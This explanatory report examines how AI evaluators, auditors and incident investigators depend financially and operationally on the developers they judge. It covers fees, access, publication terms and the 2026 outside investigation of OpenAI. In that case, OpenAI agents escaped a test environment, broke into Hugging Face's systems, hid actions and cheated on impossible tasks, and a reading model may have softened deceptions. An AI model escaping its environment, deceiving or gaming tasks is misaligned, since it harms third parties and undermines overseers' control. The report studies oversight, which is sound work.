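# Financial dependence of AI evaluators, auditors and incident investigators on the firms they judge

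## What makes an assessor of AI financially dependent on the firm it judges?

Developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, share the job of judging those models with outside assessors, who test what the models can do, check whether a developer keeps its own safety rules, or investigate accidents. The developer usually chooses the assessor and provides the access it needs, and often pays it too. An assessor is financially dependent on a developer when it needs money, or things worth money, that the developer can give or withhold. People have worried for decades about the same kind of dependence among company auditors, credit rating agencies and elected judges, and most measurements of it come from those fields.

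The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' trade body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise that a company lacks. Another reason, given in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is that a firm deciding whether its model is safe enough to release is also competing for market position, and its safety staff can come under pressure to sign off early. An outside assessor helps with this only if it is willing to report bad news. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the leading developers currently largely control what assessors examine, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to read.

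### Who judges AI developers

An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it could help someone plan a biological attack or whether it deceives its testers. The developer may use the results to decide whether to release the model, and regulators want them too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for outside evaluators of the riskiest models, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts how independent those evaluators should be.

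An auditor checks a firm's claims and practices against a stated standard. For example, if a developer has promised to limit who can copy a trained model, an auditor might check whether those limits are in force. Business customers, investors, insurers and government buyers rely on the result because few of them could check for themselves.

An incident investigator establishes what happened in an accident or a case of misbehaviour, and why. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one such investigation. OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and in the summer of 2026 outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the models had done. The victim of such an accident and any other developer running similar models need to know what the investigators find.

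An adjudicator decides a dispute or assigns responsibility, as a judge or an arbitrator does. Hardly any adjudicators exist specifically for AI yet. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority whose rulings would bind both sides when, for instance, a developer refuses an assessor's request for records.

### The channels of dependence

Money and its equivalents can reach an assessor by several routes. The examples here are invented.

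- Fees: a developer pays an auditor to check its security, and the payment is a third of the auditor's income that year.
- Repeat contracts: an evaluator that tested the spring model hopes to test the autumn one.
- In-kind support, meaning free model access, computing credits or staff time in place of cash: a university group runs its tests on credits that the developer donated.
- Access that the developer can withdraw: an evaluator takes no money but has nothing to test unless the developer lets it in before release.
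- Shares: an auditor's staff own stock in the developer, or an evaluator's main donor does.
- Future jobs: an investigator would like to work for the developer next year.

Fees make an assessor financially dependent on a client when they form a large share of its income. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under such a limit, since so few companies build the most capable models. For example, an auditor whose only clients are six developers must get at least a sixth of its fees, nearly 17 per cent, from one of them. Many assessors are also small organisations, which is why Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes them as vulnerable to direct dependence on the companies they test.

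An evaluator that takes no fees from a developer can still depend on it. The evaluator has to stay on good terms with the developer to see its future models, and Brundage and colleagues think this can create an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that would spoil the relationship. Computing credits create much the same dependence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studies who controls the resources behind AI evaluations. It counts a charitable grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it runs, but a provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's, because the provider can take them back at its discretion. The right test of dependence seems to be who can stop the support and when, whether that support is cash or access.

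How much access matters depends on the assessor's job. Buck, of the research group Redwood Research, separates assessors who generate facts, for example by attacking a developer's safeguards to see if they hold, from those who weigh existing evidence. An assessor who scores developers on their public documents doesn't need their permission, but has less information. AI Lab Watch, a ratings project, at first marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind then thought the ratings less credible. Assessors also differ in how well they could survive a falling-out with a developer. Buck wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat" to Redwood. A group that only tests unreleased models is in a much weaker position.

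Shareholdings are hard to avoid in this field because many people who know the subject have worked for a developer and still hold its stock. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to hold shares directly in the company under audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs, partly to avoid a shortage of qualified people. Kalkar and colleagues favour a stricter rule, which would exclude from a case anyone who holds such shares or whose immediate family does. A donor's shares can also affect an assessor's funding, because if a damning report lowers the developer's share price, the donor has less to give to next year's testing.

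Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before evaluators may take a job at a developer they have assessed or at one of its competitors. They accept that this would make evaluators harder to recruit.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have long distinguished independence in fact from independence in appearance. TXCPA (2026), the Texas accountants' society, defines the first as an objective and impartial state of mind, and the second as avoiding situations that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the auditor's objectivity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021) requires both of auditors of companies that report to the US securities regulator.

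The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, published in 2000, explains why the SEC regulates the appearance of independence. Outsiders can rarely observe objectivity directly, so their confidence has to rest on what they can see, and even an accurate audit is of little use if nobody believes it. The SEC's test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially, so suspicion alone is not enough.

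An assessor can have one kind of independence without the other. An auditor with a large shareholding may be scrupulous, and an evaluator with no financial tie may go easy on a developer because its staff are friends. Kalkar and colleagues note how much evaluators and developers' employees already share social circles and ideas about AI risk. A disclosed payment is therefore a reason to doubt a report but doesn't prove it wrong, and a report may well contain errors even if its assessor has nothing to disclose. Disclosure also doesn't show how much a given payment affects a verdict, or how.

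### The biasing effect: a model of renewal

Suppose that a developer hires an evaluator and receives an unusually favourable report. The evaluator may have been lenient because future support was at stake, and would otherwise have written a harsher report. This is a biasing effect. There may instead be a selection effect, where the developer chose an evaluator that already leaned its way and would have written the same report with nothing to gain. Researchers who study elected judges use this difference by looking at how judges behave in a last term, when no campaign donor can help them win another.

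The logic of bias is simple enough to write down. In its 2000 release the SEC argued that the more an auditor has at stake with a client, the more it costs the auditor to displease that client. Critics replied that auditors also have reputations to protect and lawsuits to fear. Both points fit into one inequality. An assessor that has found a flaw comes out ahead by hiding it when

(*g* − *b*) × *V* > *q* × *C*

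where *g* is the chance that the client renews after a good report, *b* the chance that it renews after a bad one, *V* the value of the future work, *q* the chance that somebody catches the omission, and *C* the cost to the assessor of being caught.

In an invented example, an assessor has a 90 per cent chance of renewal after a good report and a 60 per cent chance after a bad one, and the future work is worth $2 million. The expected gain from hiding a flaw is then 0.3 × $2 million, or $0.6 million. If exposure would cost the assessor $8 million in lost business and damages, hiding the flaw is profitable on average only when the chance of exposure is below 7.5 per cent. At 5 per cent the expected loss is $0.4 million, which is less than the gain, but at 10 per cent it is $0.8 million, which is more.

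In this model, a large fee does no damage as long as renewal does not depend on the result, because the pull is zero when *g* equals *b*, whatever the contract is worth. But *V* often includes much more than the next fee. Around 2000, some accounting firms sold audits cheaply, even at a loss, to win consulting work from the same clients. For an AI evaluator, *V* covers every future project that needs the developer's cooperation, even those a charity pays for.

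The incentive to report a flaw also depends on who within the assessing firm gains and who loses. The SEC cited studies suggesting that the partner in charge of an audit, and the partner's local office, collect most of the income from a client, whereas a scandal damages the whole firm. In the example, suppose an office would keep all of the $2 million in future work but bear only half of the $8 million loss. At a 10 per cent risk of exposure, its deterrent is $0.4 million, which is less than the pull of $0.6 million, so the office would not want the flaw reported even though the firm as a whole would.

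The terms of the inequality can change even when the people at the assessor stay the same. The law professor John C. Coffee Jr. told the SEC's hearings that a series of legal changes since 1994 had made it much harder to sue auditors successfully, while consulting for audit clients grew. The legal changes would lower the right side of the inequality, and the growth in consulting would raise the left. In AI, the chance of exposure is probably already low, because assessors mostly work under confidential contracts that each developer negotiates separately, and outsiders without the same access cannot repeat the tests.

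The inequality leaves out conscience, and many assessors would report the flaw whatever the numbers came to, so it is better read as a measure of pressure than as a forecast of conduct. The pressure can also work without conscious calculation. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned the SEC of "insidious, hard-to-pin down" influences on auditors that they might not even notice. Such influences could affect small choices, such as whether to run one more test or whether to call a weakness "serious" or "notable". These choices are also the least likely to come to light, because a test that nobody ran, unlike a suppressed result, leaves no record.

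The SEC's critics objected that nobody had proved that the growth of consulting changed how auditors behaved. The SEC did not claim to have settled the question. It relied on psychological research into how a stake in the outcome skews judgement, and on the fact that audits kept failing despite the deterrents. Those failures show that the deterrents are imperfect, but showing that consulting fees caused them would require cases where the same assessor is paid differently.

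### Selection without dishonesty

Suppose five assessors are all honest and don't care whether the developer hires them again. The work is hard, so each still makes errors. These errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, so about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the truth.

If the developer picks an assessor at random, the expected error is zero. If it can foresee the errors and picks the most lenient of the five, the error in its favour averages about 1.16 standard deviations, which is the expected value of the largest of five independent draws from a bell curve. The average would be about 0.56 with two assessors to choose from and about 1.54 with ten.

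The effect on a pass-or-fail verdict is larger than this may suggest. If a model is in truth one standard deviation too dangerous to pass, an assessor picked at random would pass it by mistake about 16% of the time. A developer who could perfectly foresee each assessor's verdict would get it passed about 58% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the five would pass it.

A developer can partly predict an assessor's errors, because assessors publish their methods and past reports, hold known opinions about which dangers are real, and talk to developers before signing a contract. A forecast that correlates only 0.5 with the actual errors still yields half the gain of perfect foresight, about 0.58 standard deviations. Picking the assessor would gain the developer nothing if the errors were random each time. The gain also shrinks if assessors tend to err together, since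 there is then less to choose between them, but a shared error misleads everyone no matter who does the picking.

A developer can choose when it is reviewed as well as who reviews it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer with discretion over reviews may be more willing to commission one when it expects favorable findings. They also discuss contracts with an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings. With such a clause, the developer wouldn't need to predict the results. It could commission five reviews and publish only the most favorable, although under the version they describe it would still have to disclose that the other four took place.

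As long as a developer chooses its own auditor, a larger and more varied pool of auditors gives it more to gain by picking a favourable one. Brundage and colleagues have good reasons to want such a pool, since it brings more expertise and more methods and avoids a single point of failure. They recognise that developers may shop for a favourable auditor, and they propose standard contract terms to prevent it. These terms can secure the same access and reporting duties for every auditor, but they do not stop a developer from preferring the one with the mildest views.

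A rule against bribery solves neither the renewal problem nor the selection problem. A bribe is a payment in return for a particular verdict, but in the renewal model the developer pays the agreed fee whether the report is good or bad. Nobody promises or asks for anything, but the assessor knows which report makes another contract more likely. A ban on fees that vary with the result fails for the same reason. Brundage and colleagues endorse such a ban but say it is not enough, since an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on what it finds. Heavier penalties for concealment could make honesty more attractive in the renewal model, because assessors would lose more if caught. They would not solve the selection problem, because the five honest assessors have concealed nothing.

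## How are AI evaluators and auditors paid today?

Organisations that assess AI developers are funded in different ways. METR, a nonprofit, relies on donations and takes no cash from developers. Apollo Research charges developers for its work. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, and the British and American governments fund their own testing institutes. However they are funded, private evaluators generally need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model or its training records.

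### METR: no fees, but free tokens

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether developers could lose control of them. It has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but has not accepted funding from any AI company. Foundations, pooled charitable funds and individuals supply most of its income. The UK's AI Security Institute also funds it, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026.

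Much of the pressure on METR's budget comes from the salaries developers pay. In an earlier, undated appeal to donors, METR explained that it was competing with developers for staff while their pay offers were rising rapidly. When developers raise salaries, an evaluator that refuses their money therefore needs more from other funders.

That appeal also set out a looser rule on gifts than METR has now. METR was then open to donations from employees of the developers it was judging, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Its current rule, in *Why donate?*, excludes any donation "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, meaning those that build the most capable models.

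Developers still support METR in kind with free tokens, the units of text by which they normally bill customers. METR calls the quantity "significant" and uses the tokens for research and everyday engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would disrupt more than one test. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably buy a good deal of ordinary model use, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model that the developer wanted to keep private.

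METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Some of those conflicts are not financial. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for being candid but thinks the statement understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and Gyges suspects that the accountants' rules would require METR to withdraw from judging Anthropic.

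### Evaluators that charge the developer

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or secretly work against their developers, thinks evaluators should be paid for their work, as assessors in older industries are. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo usually charges fair market value and will do so until the field develops something better. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also removes staff from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

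Without the ban on side payments, a developer could pay a normal fee for the evaluation and reward a mild report with a generous research grant. Apollo's rules do not remove its interest in being hired again, and they could not do so while it earns part of its income from this work.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that it went ahead because neither source exists yet.

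By the usual test of fee dependence, Accenture looks safer than any small nonprofit. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion reached it as fees, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, far below the 10 or 15 per cent that raises concern in other professions. The same fees would be a much larger share of Faculty's revenue, and Faculty's managers are the ones who will want the contract renewed.

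Accenture's other business may be a bigger problem than its evaluation fees. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies adopt AI. A report that Claude was unsafe could embarrass Accenture in front of clients to whom it had recommended Claude, and a quarrel with Anthropic could disrupt its own software work. Accenture's size gives it some protection, since Anthropic would hardly want to lose the tool's biggest customer. But these interests still give Accenture reasons to hope that Claude is safe, apart from any future evaluation fees.

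### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A developer can also pay for the test itself. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a collection of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures progress in AI. Epoch did not mention OpenAI's role when it presented the benchmark in November 2024. It acknowledged the funding only in December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath for its new model, o3. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI was paying.

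Epoch said that OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems. Nobody showed that OpenAI broke the promise, but outsiders could not check. They had also read the first results without knowing that OpenAI, one of the companies being tested, owned most of the problems. Epoch's leaders conceded that they should have pushed harder for the right to disclose the arrangement.

Epoch AI now commits on its *Funders* page to disclosing research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. The commitment on data access matters most here, because disclosing only that OpenAI had sponsored the benchmark would not have told readers that OpenAI could see the answers. Epoch also lists its engagements with companies, but may omit those worth less than $30,000.

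Epoch kept working for developers. The list includes two more projects for OpenAI in 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data and a checking tool for a related set of open problems, as well as evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. When choosing partners, Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants would. Most of its money comes from donors, including a $22.7 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so it could probably afford to lose any one of these clients.

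### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies funded by taxpayers, so their testers don't need to win further contracts from developers. Some public money also goes to private assessors, including British and European funding for METR.

A publicly funded institute still needs a company's permission to test its model unless the law gives it a right of access. It also depends on ministers for its budget, and a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may not welcome a report that drives one away. The institute's staff would therefore have reason to care how a report affects investment, even if no company had ever paid them.

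### Evaluators inside the developer

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because a model can do damage while the developer is still using it internally, and that much of the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. In Apollo's view, tests of the final version could not have caught the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

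Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap. They belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer, with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting such a team and urged its competitors to do the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both men left open most of what an evaluator would need to know before starting work, including who would pay and who would have the final say on publication.

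Anthropic announced its first team on 15 October. Six METR employees would work at Anthropic, which would supply their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial criteria. The operational criterion is harder to reconcile with this arrangement, because the six employees rely on Anthropic for workspace and equipment and can stay only as long as it allows.

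OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because each team gets the access OpenAI agrees it needs for a particular project rather than the access an employee would have. METR, for example, will set its own priorities, but only within one selected training run.

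Mowshowitz also doubts that Goodfire's role counts as independent assessment. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. According to a press report, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire places some value on its independence, though the prospect of another offer that large could still influence its judgment.

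### Who controls what evaluators publish

METR's agreements with developers show how much the right to publish can vary. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 under what it called a standard non-disclosure agreement. Early in 2026, it examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the joint public version, but METR said they had no editorial control. METR could also assure readers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report noted otherwise.

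Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. But Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers made small changes after its feedback while keeping all their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that, by the time the review appeared, Anthropic had already agreed to let METR publish its conclusions without a veto.

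The next assessment, published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose the redactions and list much of what it could not discuss.

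The difference probably has more to do with access than with a change in Anthropic's attitude. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only the company's internal risk report, so there was little to remove. The November team had seen far more, and an evaluator with better access has more confidential information to withhold. The redactions were still a serious loss to readers. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to weigh it. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on the evaluator's judgement, which outsiders had to take on trust.

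METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This is some evidence that an evaluator can publicly contradict the company it evaluates, but weak evidence about what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop training a model, which would hurt Anthropic far more.

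Apollo's terms at OpenAI are more detailed. As Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something, such as that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

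This rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, which is reasonable. But it also gives the company some control over evidence from conversations with staff, and access to those conversations is one of the main advantages an embedded evaluator is supposed to have over an outsider. The right to report a refusal is therefore important. How useful it is will depend on whether Apollo can say enough about the subject for readers to understand what OpenAI declined to confirm.

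### Donors who own shares

An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still depend on people who have invested in them. METR's ban, as described to donors, applies to employees of frontier AI companies. That description doesn't cover early investors or former employees with large shareholdings, who could have far more at stake than a junior programmer. Bak-Coleman (2026) similarly complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations promoted by the AI Evaluator Forum, allows an evaluator's donors to hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

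A donor's stake in an AI developer matters more when it makes up more of the donor's wealth. If a damning report cut a developer's share price by 5 per cent, a hypothetical foundation with $1 billion, 2 per cent of it in those shares, would lose $1 million. That is a thousandth of its wealth, so its grants need hardly change. A donor with the same wealth but 80 per cent of it in the developer would lose $40 million. That donor could easily be both an evaluator's largest supporter and the person most hurt by its work.

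Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 affects both kinds of donor. Foundations that hold ordinary investment funds may now own small amounts of Anthropic without anyone having chosen to. Early shareholders can sell more easily. A donor who sells the shares and gives away the cash no longer has a reason to worry about Anthropic's share price, so the flotation could make some charitable money more independent. A promise to give from shares the donor still holds makes the money less independent, because the donor still has a reason to worry about the price.

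Assessors can also own shares in the industry they assess. Epoch AI discloses that it invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that the gains would give it more money if AI advances quickly, which is when its work would matter most. This is a sensible hedge for a research group, but it also means that Epoch ranks companies in an industry whose success benefits it financially, although the effect of any one ranking on a diversified portfolio must be tiny.

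### Rules for independence

More than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), through the AI Evaluator Forum on the day that Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. The letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. It would rule out evaluators that a developer owns or governs, and any payment that depends on the findings. It also says that an evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Accenture seems to fail that condition because it is the largest user of Anthropic's Claude Code.

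Their demand for protection against retaliation is more ambitious. They want evaluators to be confident of keeping their funding even after an unflattering report. In the renewal model, this would eliminate the pull towards leniency. None of the contracts described above clearly provides that assurance. METR comes closest on cash, since its donors can keep funding it whatever Anthropic thinks of it.

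The signatories offer AEF-1 as an example of the terms they have in mind and name METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, as early adopters. As Bak-Coleman reads it, the standard's check on employment misses jobs that ended recently, past consulting and job offers still under discussion. He also objects that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. His main example is a hypothetical evaluator whose sister works for the developer and whose father has invested in it. The father's charity also funds the evaluator, and during the evaluation the sister offers the evaluator a job at four times his salary.

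Longer disclosure forms could close several of these gaps. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is more fundamental, because declaring past payments doesn't reveal an evaluator's hope of being invited back. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, goes beyond disclosure by proposing limits on fees and shares, but these don't address that problem either.

### Should developers pay and host their assessors?

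The developers' best argument for hosting evaluators is that an evaluator inside the company can see confidential material and tell the public what follows from it. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to the safety of its models, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its training, is commercially sensitive. Hosting evaluators should also make leaks less likely, so a developer might reasonably prefer to keep its most valuable secrets on its own machines. The evaluator METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

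Direct payment also lets the work start now, before anyone has set up a common fund, and the fees let evaluators compete for the few people who know how to do it. It also seems fairer than having charities pay for safety tests on the products of very rich companies. Epoch AI charges consultants' rates to avoid accidentally subsidising its partners.

These are mostly arguments for access and for making developers bear the cost. They don't show that the developer should also choose the evaluator or pay it directly. Anthropic more or less concedes this by calling for pooled or government funding, and METR's team at Anthropic shows that a developer can host people whom someone else pays. No developer has yet given up choosing its evaluators, although new AI laws may take away some of that choice.

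Critics doubt that current teams can achieve much even with good access. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports questions about both the state of the science and the field's independence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the effort may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making real decisions.

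Gyges thinks METR has too few staff to check a company like Anthropic, and objects most to Amodei's comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The law requires bank supervisors to be there, and a bank can't remove them after a bad report, whereas Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

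## What happened when outsiders investigated OpenAI's 2026 incident?

Three outside researchers went to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to investigate AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their findings and the terms on which OpenAI gave them access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. OpenAI paid no fee, so the case shows what pressure remains on investigators without the most obvious kind, payment from the firm they investigate.

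### What METR wanted and what it got

METR had published a proposal for such inquiries on 28 July, a day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted developers to keep systematic records of incidents, and independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would establish what the agents had done and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, look for the causes in training, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

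The agreement with OpenAI was for a narrower investigation. The investigators' first visit began on the evening of 29 July, the day of the agreement, and lasted two days. OpenAI set the period under study, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a seventh question, about whether the test itself had contributed to the incident.

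The investigators could not ask how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse under different conditions. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes, and a compromise of its systems that continued after 13 July. Much of what the agreement left out concerned OpenAI's conduct rather than its models'. Investigators working on these terms could embarrass OpenAI by showing how badly its agents had behaved, but they could hardly conclude that a particular decision by its managers was to blame.

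OpenAI's extra question was reasonable, and the answer was yes. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into by the route the agents had to use, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's question is also the only one of the seven that gives readers a reason to blame the test for what the agents did.

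The investigators couldn't run the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they relied on OpenAI to supply the data they asked for. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming.

On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in a draft that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. The two sets overlapped, so the total was roughly 1,300. To check the new set, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages between agents and tried to find the transcript each came from.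 They concluded that they now had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. A less cooperative company could have left them with only the first 285 transcripts.

### Free credits and an OpenAI model

METR's policy let the investigators accept free credits for running OpenAI's models, and they used about $400,000 worth in six days. That was about 0.6 per cent of the funding METR had recently raised, so the saving is unlikely to have mattered much to METR. OpenAI also gave help that would have been harder to buy. It raised the limit on how fast the investigators could use the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also switched off filters that had interfered with the work because it dealt with hacking, a step the investigators called crucial.

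The investigators needed all this because nobody could have read the transcripts in six days, as many ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. But about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol.

Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators had another AI agent review the case, and that agent suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators never caught Sol lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

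These errors did not all favour OpenAI. The investigators worried that Sol's summaries were too charitable about the agents' deceptions, but also that the summaries made the agents look cleverer and better coordinated than they were. A longer inquiry would have reduced the problem, since the investigators believed a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes. Some readers asked whether the investigators could have used another company's model, which would at least have provided a second opinion from one that had not taken part in the attack.

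### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the report could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but the company could redact anything else that was not already public. The private version of the report quoted the agents' reasoning word for word more than a hundred times. OpenAI allowed only thirty of these quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. In response to OpenAI's comments on the draft, the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

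The report opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR had put almost the same statement on its report about four developers earlier in the year. The assurance is valuable because giving it falsely would mean lying, which is a much bigger step for an investigator than being tactful. But it covers only information that OpenAI took out, not criticism that the investigators softened themselves or questions that they had no permission to ask. The investigators also had to decide what counted as important, and any pressure they felt about the rest of the report could have affected that decision too.

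### The footnote on future invitations

The investigators acknowledged such pressure in a footnote, writing that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. They also wanted developers to keep sharing information about incidents, and they knew their report might discourage a developer from bringing in outsiders after a future incident. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

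They did not say which judgement calls they meant. Such worries are unlikely to have made the report harsher, so presumably they made some of it gentler.

METR has an obvious interest in being allowed to investigate again. Wanting to keep developers willing to be investigated is a more public-spirited motive, and an investigator who cared nothing about METR's future could still share it. If a slightly gentler report now means that the public learns about several more incidents next year, the public could well be better off. But readers can't tell how much they have given up in return.

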